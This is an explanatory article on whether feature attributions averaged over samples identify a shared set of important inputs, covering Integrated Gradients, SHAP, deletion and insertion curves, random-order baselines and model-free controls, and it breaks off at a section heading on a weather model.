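# Do Feature Attributions Find a Set of Important Inputs Shared Across Samples?

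## What is the difference between an attribution for one sample and one for a whole dataset?

Feature attribution is a family of methods that explain the output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. The model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers, its features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a piece of tissue is cancerous. The features may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the activity levels of genes. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit a set of training samples, and researchers then check it on held-out samples, which were not used in training. For instance, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to tell 33 types of tumour apart using the activity of 15,401 genes in 9,853 tissue samples, in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*. Their standard network reached a balanced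 accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 94.3%. Attribution is meant to identify which genes the network relied on, which the accuracy doesn't show.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of $d$ numbers, where the $j$-th number is feature $j$'s contribution to the prediction for one input $x$. The contribution is relative to a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this kind of explanation local because it concerns an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across the entire dataset.

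An attribution for one sample or for a whole dataset can describe either the model or the data, and it is easy to confuse the two. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that a model can often predict well from only some of the informative features, so a gene that the model does not use may still carry plenty of information about the tumour.

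### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves the input in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

The derivative measures how fast the output changes when feature $j$ alone changes slightly. The integral averages that rate over the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in feature $j$. Averaging over the path matters because a feature's effect can level off. For example, the function $\min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, even though the feature produced the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients gives the feature the full 1. In general, the scores of all the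 features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Imagine revealing the features of a sample one by one and crediting each with the change in the expected output at the moment of its reveal. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give the more widely used version, interventional SHAP, as

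$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{T \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big(v_{T\cup\{j\}}(x) - v_T(x)\big), \qquad v_T(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all features and $T$ runs over the subsets that leave out $j$. The quantity $v_T(x)$ is the average output when the features in $T$ keep this sample's values and all the others take values drawn from the data. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

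Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the reference at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley rule gives each feature half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Neither answer is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on choices like these. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So even for a single sample, the order of features depends on the method and the reference.

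### From a table of scores to one ranking

Suppose that a researcher computes attributions for $n$ samples and writes them into a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, so that $A_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ in sample $i$. Each row is one explanation. Sorting a row by the size of its entries gives the per-sample ranking for that sample, and nothing forces the $n$ rankings to agree. A shared ranking, a single order of the features for every sample, requires one number per column. Two formulas are common:

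$$\text{signed mean: } \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute attribution: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_{ij}|$$

The signed mean averages the attributions across samples and then takes the absolute value. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both the signed mean and the mean absolute attribution to decide which parts of a time series to keep. It recommends the signed mean for giving less weight to features whose contribution switches between positive and negative from sample to sample. The mean absolute attribution finds the features with the largest attributions on average, whether positive or negative.

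The two can differ drastically. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, as Lundberg and Lee note. If we average the signed scores over the same data used to compute the expectation, every feature gets exactly zero, however large its weight. Averaging the absolute scores instead gives $|w_j|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean, which is a more sensible summary.

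Averaging absolute values is also what most people do. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes the resulting ranking as the usual format for reporting SHAP results over a dataset, and criticizes it for omitting direction, uncertainty and stability. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several recent scientific papers that sort, select and interpret features this way, although SHAP's inventors designed it to explain single predictions.

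Samples also differ in how large their scores are overall, and a few samples with huge scores can decide a plain average. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, found that the scale of the top scores varied significantly between samples, and so rescaled each sample's scores to the same length before comparing them. Their 2024 paper builds a class ranking, one order of the features per class, on the same principle. For class $k$, with $n_k$ training samples that the model classifies correctly, the score of feature $j$ is

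$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k} \frac{|A_{ij}|}{\lVert A_i \rVert}, \qquad \lVert A_i \rVert = \sqrt{A_{i1}^2 + \dots + A_{id}^2}$$

Suppose one of ten samples has scores of 100 and 0 for two features, and the other nine have scores of 0 and 1. The unscaled means are 10 and 0.9, so the first feature is far ahead because of one sample. Scaling each sample's scores changes the means to 0.1 and 0.9, but the scaled scores no longer show how strongly the model responded to each sample.

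To get a single ranking over all the classes, Bontonou and colleagues average the class scores, so a tumour type with 36 samples counts as much as one with 1,095. A plain average over samples would give larger classes more weight. These formulas summarise the same table in different ways and can produce different rankings, and none of them is the correct one.

### Mattering here, on average, and in most samples

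Readers of such rankings tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a feature mattered for one sample, which depends on a single entry of the table. The second is that it matters on average, which depends on the mean of its column. The third is that it matters for most samples, which depends on how many entries in the column are large, measured for instance by the share of samples in which $|A_{ij}|$ exceeds some threshold or the feature ranks in the top ten.

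A feature's mean absolute attribution over a dataset does not show how many samples the feature matters for. The mean is 1 for a feature that scores 1 in each of a hundred samples, and also for a feature that scores 100 in one sample and 0 in the other ninety-nine. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using a model of mortality risk built on 14,407 people and 79 features. The standard bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values combines the size of an effect with its prevalence. When they plotted one dot per person instead, many medical test results had long tails, with little effect for nearly everyone and a very large effect for a few people whose values were far out of range. Features low on the shared ranking could be extremely important for particular individuals. A feature can also rank high only because of a small group of samples.

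### Sufficient and necessary sets

Rankings score features one at a time, but people usually want a set: the twenty genes to measure, say. Two different tests apply to a set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) states both for a single prediction, and the notation from SHAP carries over. A set $T$ is sufficient for $x$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if keeping only the features in $T$ preserves the output:

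$$|f(x) - v_T(x)| \le \epsilon$$

It is necessary if removing $T$ and keeping everything else, $\bar T$, brings the output down to what the model returns with no information about the sample:

$$|v_{\bar T}(x) - v_{\emptyset}| \le \epsilon$$

A set of features can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test when the features outside it also carry enough information for the prediction. Bontonou and colleagues studied a linear classifier that distinguishes 33 cancer types using 16,335 genes. They estimated that keeping a sample's 49 top-ranked genes was enough to preserve its prediction, but that about 817 would have to be removed to damage it. The 49 genes must be one of many adequate selections, so a biologist would be wrong to take them for the genes that drive the classification.

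In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call a set of features globally sufficient if, for every possible input, the values of those features alone determine the prediction. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but there is only one minimal globally sufficient set.

The function "$x_1$ or $x_2$" is the smallest example. When both features are 1, either alone guarantees the output, so neither is indispensable. When only one feature is 1, that feature is indispensable, so the global set has to contain both. Bassan and colleagues prove that, in general, the unique global set consists of exactly those features that are indispensable for at least one input. The set can therefore include features that don't matter for most inputs.

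### A toy model

For example, imagine a model that adds up five features for each of four samples. The features are a shared feature S and four private features, P1 to P4. In sample $i$, P$i$ contributes 5, S contributes 3 and the rest contribute 0, so the output is always 8. With zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return these contributions exactly.

| | S | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Output |
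|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sample 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sample 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Sample 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | |

A different feature ranks first in each sample, and it is never S. But S ranks first by mean absolute attribution, with a mean of 3 compared with 1.25 for the next highest. Both results are correct, because P1 contributes the most in sample 1 and S is the only feature that contributes to all four outputs. The smallest set that preserves the output exactly for sample 1 is S and P1, while a single set that does so for all four samples needs all five features.

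In this example, S has the highest average and also appears in the most samples, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If each private feature contributed 13 instead of 5, it would average 3.25 and rank above S, despite contributing nothing to three of the four samples. The scores also depend on the reference. If the reference were the mean of the four samples instead of zero, S would score 0 in every sample because it never varies.

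Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) observe in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that most dataset-level scores are averages over a finite set of samples, used as a proxy for a score over the whole population. If the samples are drawn at random from the population, their average is an unbiased estimate of the population average, but it still has the ambiguity of any average described above. Training samples are also not a fresh draw relative to the model, because the model was fitted to them.

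Researchers can test a shared ranking by removing features in ranked order and recording the model's output, which gives a deletion curve. They can also use methods such as SAGE, which score features by their effect on the model's error over a dataset. In both cases, they need to determine whether a ranking averaged over training samples identifies inputs that matter for samples in general.

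## How does a deletion curve test a shared ranking?

If a shared ranking is right, removing its top features should damage the model's predictions on samples that played no part in making it. The test has six steps:

1. Compute attributions for the training samples.
2. Aggregate them into one score per feature, for example the mean absolute attribution.
3. Sort the features by that score and fix the order.
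4. In every held-out sample, swap the first feature in the order for a replacement value, such as zero or the training mean, and record the model's output.
5. Swap the second feature as well, record the outputs again, and continue until every feature is gone.
6. Average the outputs over the held-out samples at each step.

Plotting these averages against the number of features removed gives the deletion curve. Write $\pi(1), \pi(2), \dots$ for the features in ranked order, $T_k$ for the first $k$ of them, $r$ for the replacement values and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the held-out samples. The height of the curve after $k$ removals is

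$$D(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\big(r_{T_k},\, x_{i,\bar T_k}\big)$$

where the features in $T_k$ take their replacement values and the others keep the values they have in sample $i$. For a classifier, $f$ is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact sample, though some researchers plot accuracy instead. A good ranking makes the curve fall early. Only the order matters, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out, so doubling every score would leave the curve unchanged.

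*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies a version of this test to tabular data. On a dataset for predicting income, it averages attributions over 36,177 training samples into one ranking of 104 columns. It then replaces the top 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the columns with their training means and measures accuracy on 9,045 test samples. It also retrains the model after each round of removals, so the test measures what a new model could learn from the remaining columns rather than what the original model relies on.

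### Each sample in its own order

The usual deletion test ranks features separately for each sample instead of using a shared ranking. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for tabular data. The researcher computes an attribution for each test sample, sorts that sample's features by attribution, and at step $k$ replaces the $k$-th feature in that order. The first step may replace age in one person's record and occupation in another's. The researcher then averages the outputs across samples to get a single curve, but the features replaced at each step differ from sample to sample.

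This is a reasonable test of whether the individual explanations are right, but it is no evidence for a shared set of features. If we drop the shared feature S from the toy model in the previous section, each of the four samples depends on one private feature, which contributes 5. In per-sample order, the mean output falls from 5 to 0 after a single removal, and no ranking could do better, even though no feature matters to more than one sample. Any single order applied to all four samples gives mean outputs of 3.75, 2.5, 1.25 and 0 after successive removals, which is also what random order gives on average.

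The usual test also computes the ranking on the same sample it then deletes inputs from, whereas the shared test fixes the ranking before using the held-out samples. The shared ranking can therefore perform poorly on held-out samples either because the samples have little in common or because the ranking overfits the training samples. Deleting inputs in the same fixed order on the training samples helps distinguish these two causes.

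Per-sample order can adapt to each sample and usually gives the steeper curve, but this isn't guaranteed. Hameed and colleagues measured the area between each curve and the random-order curve, averaged over five datasets, three attribution methods and three kinds of replacement value. When the attributions used reference inputs from the opposite class, the area was 0.229 for per-sample order and 0.112 for shared order. With the sample's nearest neighbours as references, the result reversed, with 0.037 for per-sample order and 0.087 for shared order. Averaging probably cancels some of the noise in poor attributions. The per-sample curve is therefore a useful comparison, but not the best possible curve.

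### The toy model under three orders

With S back in the model, each output starts at 8: S contributes 3, the sample's own private feature contributes 5, and the replacement value is zero. Suppose that the held-out samples are of the same four kinds, in equal numbers. The mean outputs are then:

| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample order | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
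| Shared order | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Random order (expected) | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |

The per-sample order deletes each sample's private feature first and S second, after which further deletions don't change the output. The shared order starts with S, which has the highest mean absolute attribution, and deleting it lowers every sample's output by 3. Each later step deletes one private feature, which lowers the output by 5 for a quarter of the samples and so lowers the mean by 1.25. In random order, each deletion lowers the output by a fifth of its original value on average.

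The last column summarises each curve in one number. The gap between random and per-sample order is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. The shared order improves on random order by 0.7, which closes about 27% of that gap. The shared ranking correctly identifies S, but most of what the individual explanations identified does not carry over from one sample to the next. How much an improvement over random order matters depends on how strong that baseline is, which the next section discusses.

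### Areas, insertion curves and prediction gaps

The average in the table is the area under the deletion curve, up to scaling, and lower is better. Some researchers report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) instead, which averages the drops in output over the first $K$ removals:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(D(0) - D(k)\big)$$

A higher score is better on this measure. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, trace it to a 2016 study of image classifiers by Samek and colleagues. That study replaced blocks of pixels with random noise, stopped after 100 blocks (about a sixth of the image), and averaged the curves over many images. Each image had its own deletion order, so the averaged curve did not reflect a shared one.

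The result depends on the stopping point $K$. In the toy model, the shared order closes 41% of the gap if the test stops after one removal but 27% if it runs to the end, because the only widely shared feature comes first.

An insertion curve runs the other way. It starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores them in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early:

$$I(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\big(x_{i,T_k},\, r_{\bar T_k}\big)$$

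Deletion identifies a small necessary set of features when removing just those features makes the output collapse, and insertion identifies a small sufficient set when restoring just those features makes it recover. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses the same two measures, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and averages each over several set sizes.

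Hama and colleagues show that the two curves carry the same information in an additive model, such as the toy model. In other models, the best ranking can differ between the two curves. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) compares a family of reweighted Shapley values on decision trees and finds that the member with the best insertion score often does not have the best deletion score. A laboratory that wants twenty genes to measure needs a sufficient set, so it should look at the insertion curve first.

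Bontonou and colleagues use two related measures for gene expression. They define the prediction gap as the fall in the probability of the true class, counting a rise as zero:

$$\max\big(f(x) - f(\tilde x),\, 0\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the sample with some genes set to their average values. They plot the gap against the proportion of genes removed and take the area under that curve. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) removes the highest-ranked genes first. A PGI close to 1 means that the prediction fails early, so a small set is necessary. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) removes the lowest-ranked genes first. A PGU close to 0 means that the prediction survives until only a few top genes remain, so a small set is sufficient.

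The previous section's estimates of 49 sufficient genes and 817 necessary ones come from these areas. If the gap stays at zero until only 49 of 16,335 genes remain and then jumps to 1, the PGU is 49/16,335, or 0.003. If it stays at zero until 817 genes are gone and then jumps to 1, the PGI is 0.95. Real curves change gradually, so the counts are rough.

Bontonou and colleagues compute both gaps in per-sample order, but either can also be computed in a shared order. In the toy model, removing the least important features first in per-sample order gives outputs of 8, 8, 8, 5 and 0 after each removal, so two features are enough for each sample. Removing the least important features first in the shared order gives 6.75, 5.5, 4.25, 3 and 0. The mean output drops at the first step, and no small set of features is sufficient for every sample.

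*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that applies the insertion idea to the internal parts of language models. A method uses training examples to score the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the connections, and gives the rest the values they would take on a contrasting input. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains on test examples. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

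In the language model GPT-2 Small, the average distance from the full model's behaviour on this task was 0.75 when connections were scored randomly and 0.03 when they were scored by a method based on Integrated Gradients. A single ranking can therefore work very well across samples. However, the sentences in this task all follow similar templates, so a model probably processes them in much the same way, while tumours or photographs may have less in common.

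### What a weak shared curve can mean

If the shared curve is little better than random order while the per-sample curve falls steeply, the samples may depend on different features, with no shared set to find, or a good shared set may exist that the aggregation missed. The shared curve can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests only one order.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, show how much the choice of aggregation can matter. They applied LIME to two networks, one that classified 3,000 short reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a document. They aggregated the same LIME scores in three ways and deleted words from each document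 in the order of each shared ranking.

The first formula ranked words by the square root of their summed absolute attributions, which gives the same order as ranking by mean absolute attribution. This ranking did only slightly better than random order on both tasks, and its curve was no steeper at the start. Common words such as "the" and "and" can rank high under this formula because their small scores add up across many documents.

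Dividing each word's sum by the number of documents in which it had a non-zero score worked much better. A formula that lowered the rank of words whose scores were spread over many classes also worked much better, and it did best on the newsgroup posts. Anyone who had tried only the first formula might have concluded that the words had no useful shared order.

This result has two limitations. Van der Linden and colleagues built and tested the rankings on the same documents, so it doesn't show that the better rankings hold for new ones. Their deletion rule also skips words that a document doesn't contain, so the first step removes the highest-ranked word present in each document, which can differ between documents.

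In the toy model, averaging only over non-zero scores gives each private feature 5 and S 3, so S comes last. If every sample loses the same feature at each step, this is the worst possible order, with an average output of 3.9 compared with 3.2 for random order. But if the test skips absent features, each sample loses its own private feature first and then S, as in per-sample order, so a ranking that puts the only shared feature last would get a perfect score. A test for a shared set should therefore remove the same features from every sample.

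A shared order can also be suboptimal when every attribution is correct and all the samples agree. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features, which raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 alone. The first two overlap, so together they might add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Swapping the second and third gives 3, 4 and 4.5, and so a larger area under the curve. If every sample behaved like this, the per-sample rankings would be identical, but their average would still not be the best order.

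### Searching for the best fixed order

We can tell the two readings apart by searching directly for a fixed deletion order, choosing the one with the best curve on the training samples and testing it on held-out samples. If this order does much better than the aggregated ranking, the aggregation was the problem. If even the best fixed order does poorly, the samples share few important inputs.

The search is easy for the toy model because, although five features have 120 possible orders, the area depends only on the position of S. The average output is 2.5 if S comes first, then 2.85, 3.2, 3.55 and 3.9 as it moves down the order. Putting S first is therefore best, and ranking by mean absolute attribution already does this. So the first reading is correct here, and the shared curve is well above the per-sample curve because the samples depend on different features. Hama and colleagues prove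 that sorting features by their contributions gives the best order for additive models.

With $d$ features there are $d!$ possible orders, which is more than three million for ten features. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proposes using beam search instead of trying them all. Beam search tries each feature in first place, keeps the few best beginnings, extends each by one feature, and repeats. The paper applies it to one input at a time, but the same procedure would work with a score averaged over many samples.

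A more scalable approach is to adjust the ranking by gradient descent, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel do in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) to maximise the area under the insertion curve. Computing the whole curve at every training step would be too slow for an image with many thousands of pixels, so they pick a few values of $k$ at random and evaluate the model with only the top $k$ pixels in place. On average, this gives the correct area. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation to the top-$k$ selection.

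Møller and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images to produce such scores, and tested it on 1,000 others with four image classifiers. They measured the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Their method averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which masks random parts of the image, and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other. Schinagl and colleagues optimise both areas in a similar way. These results show that a better order than the one from standard attributions often exists, even for a single image. Both methods give every image its own ranking, so the results aren't evidence about shared features.

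In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn one order for a whole dataset by giving each internal component of a language model a single score. They again draw $k$ at random at each training step and keep the top $k$ components. On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, their order reached an average area under the insertion curve of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. (The area can exceed 1 because part of a model may favour the correct answer more strongly than the whole model does.) It also beat Integrated Gradients and the other methods they tested themselves. So on these tasks, the attribution methods had not found the best shared order.

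A failed search is harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues included a method that learns which connections to keep. On a multiple-choice task, its selection ended up at a distance of 0.20 from the full model's behaviour, while the best attribution method reached 0.05, so the learned selection was clearly not the best available. Failing to find a good shared order is therefore evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on the search.

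A single order also can't always give the best set of features at every size, because, as Møller and colleagues point out, the best set of $k$ features need not be contained in the best set of $k+1$. For example, suppose that feature C adds 2 to the output, while A and B add 5 together and nothing separately. The best single feature is C, but the best pair is A and B. The order A, B, C gives outputs of 0, 5 and 7 and has the largest area, even though A adds nothing alone. Møller and colleagues prove that if the best sets are nested, the order with the largest area gives the best set at every size, but they call that assumption "arguably unrealistic" for many real models.

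The problem may matter less in some settings. Arora and colleagues also ran two older methods that learn a separate selection of components for each size, and the selections were nearly nested. This is somewhat reassuring for language models on these tasks, though the older methods may not have found the best set at each size either. Someone who needs exactly twenty genes can avoid the problem by searching for the best set of twenty instead of taking the top twenty from a ranking.

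## What does a comparison with random order show?

Removing features usually damages a prediction, whichever features they are, because the model has less information and receives combinations of values that weren't in its training data. So a falling deletion curve isn't evidence for a ranking until we know how far it would have fallen anyway. The random-order baseline measures this by removing features in random order from the same samples, using the same replacement values, and averaging over several orders. The gap between the two curves is the part of the damage that depends on which features were removed first.

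### The expected shape of the random curve

In an additive model, the output is a sum of one term per feature. Replacing feature $j$ in sample $x$ lowers the output by a fixed amount $c_j(x)$, no matter which other features are already missing. After $k$ random removals, each feature is missing with probability $k/d$, so the expected output is

$$R(k) = f(x) - \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j(x) = \Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)f(x) + \frac{k}{d}\,f(r)$$

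The random-order curve is a straight line from the output on the intact sample to the output when every feature has its replacement value. The line is the same whether one feature determines the whole prediction or all features contribute equally.

Redundancy bends the line upwards. Suppose that $m$ features carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. The prediction survives until all $m$ are gone, and the probability that the first $k$ removals include all of them is

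$$\frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-m+1)}{d(d-1)\cdots(d-m+1)} \approx \Big(\frac{k}{d}\Big)^m$$

If any one of five features among thousands is enough for a prediction, removing half of all the features leaves the prediction unchanged in about 97% of random orders. If all five are required, the prediction stays unchanged in only about 3%.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use four small models to show how much this matters for scores. Each has four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. They work out the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach, averaging the drop in output over all four removals. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the random baseline:

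| Model | Expected output after 1, 2, 3 and 4 random removals | Lowest AOPC | Random AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0 | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.6 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.5, 0.17, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

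A score of 0.65 is slightly better than random for the first two models, impossible for the third and the worst possible for the fourth. The range of possible scores also differs between trained language models. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They recommend rescaling each score between its lowest and highest possible values, which beam search can approximate. Comparing with random order corrects for the shape of the curve but doesn't show the highest possible score, so an improvement of 0.1 over random may be nearly the largest possible for one model and a small fraction of it for another.

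Redundancy can also make important features look no better than random ones if the test removes too few. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that estimate how much blood the heart pumps per beat from 32 frames of ultrasound video. They covered the left ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image and compared the effect with covering an equal area elsewhere. Covering the ventricle only in the two frames that an expert had annotated moved one model's prediction by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control area. Covering it in all 32 frames moved the prediction about twice as much as covering the control area did. With only two frames covered, the model had been able to recover the missing information from the other 30.

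### Why one random order is not enough

A single random order can remove the most important feature first by luck. In the toy model with the shared feature S, the shared ranking's average output of 2.5 is better than the random average of 3.2, but one random order in five also puts S first and does exactly as well. If every sample gets the same random order, the standard deviation of the average output across orders is 0.49.

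The result looks very different if each sample gets its own random order. The expected curve is unchanged, because a sample's expected output after $k$ random removals doesn't depend on the orders used for other samples. But lucky and unlucky orders cancel out across samples. With 1,000 held-out samples, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.05, whereas with a shared random order it stays at 0.49 however many samples there are. With separate orders, the shared ranking therefore appears to be 15 standard deviations better than chance.

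Published papers use both baselines. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) shuffles the words of each text separately, which suits a test of individual explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 100 random pixel orders to each of 10,000 small photographs. With so many images, the uncertainty about each attribution method's mean score was almost too small to see on the plots, but the band around the random baseline was still visible.

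A claim about a shared ranking needs the second kind of baseline, which tests whether this fixed order is better than other fixed orders. If $b$ out of $B$ random orders do at least as well as the ranking, the usual estimate of the probability that chance alone would produce this result is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The lowest possible estimate is 0.25 with three random orders and 0.01 with 99. The spread across random orders will usually be much smaller for a model that combines thousands of small contributions than for the toy model, but researchers need to measure it to know.

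### Rankings that ignore the model

Even a large improvement over random order can be easy to achieve. Many datasets contain features that are almost always zero, such as black pixels at the edge of a scan or genes that are not expressed in nearly every sample. If the replacement value is also zero, replacing these features almost never changes the input, and random order spends most of its early steps on them.

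For example, suppose an additive model has 100 features, of which 20 contribute equally and 80 are always zero. Removing features in random order gives an average output of about 50% of the original. Removing the 20 active features first, in any order, lowers the average to about 10%. We could find those 20 features without running the model.

Some attribution methods have this advantage built in. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's gradients by its distance from the reference, so averaging absolute attributions over many samples would tend to rank features by that distance even if the gradients were noise. A shared ranking therefore needs to be compared with rankings by input size, variance and how often each feature is active, all computed without the model.

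In the toy model, S is active in every sample and has the largest average size, so ranking inputs by either measure puts S first and does exactly as well as the attributions. Ranking by variance puts S last, because S never varies, and gives the worst possible curve. The strongest control depends on the data, so it is worth running several.

An edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness, is a natural control for images. Tomsett and colleagues compared five methods and found that an edge detector was among the best two when they removed the least relevant pixels first. One likely reason is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. It ranked low when they removed the most relevant pixels first. SHAP did well in that test, but was worse than random order when they removed the least relevant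 pixels first.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared 16 attribution methods with two edge detectors, random scores and the raw image. They built images by placing simple shapes on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels mattered. In two of their four tasks, one edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods when neighbouring background pixels were correlated.

In a later experiment, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a faint watermark to some photographs. In one version the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another it appeared equally often on both, and in a third it was absent during training. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they separated the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when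 the watermark no longer helped to predict the class.

The attributions barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative or merely present during training. That difference explained 2 to 3% of the variation in how much importance the five methods gave to the watermark's area, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%. An edge detector and the raw image also gave the watermarked area more weight.

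Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect the test image and not what the model learned. This may be too strong, because networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on watermarked images. The watermark therefore affected their output, and an attribution method should reflect that. But the experiment does show that a high average attribution can come from a feature's visibility, which a model-free control would detect.

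A ranking that reflects the task but not the model being explained is a harder control than random order. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explained a language model trained to predict income and heart disease from rows of a table. It compared the deletion curves for its attributions with those for random order and for a ranking computed for XGBoost, a model based on decision trees. Deleting features in the order given by its attributions did more damage than either. Since the XGBoost ranking also reflects which columns predict the outcome, the extra damage suggests that the attributions captured something specific to the language model. However, *TABSHAP* scores each row separately, so this result does not test a shared ranking.

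Researchers have applied similar controls to features inside language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation with the behaviour. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features with random ones that are similarly active.

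### A weather model tested with both controls

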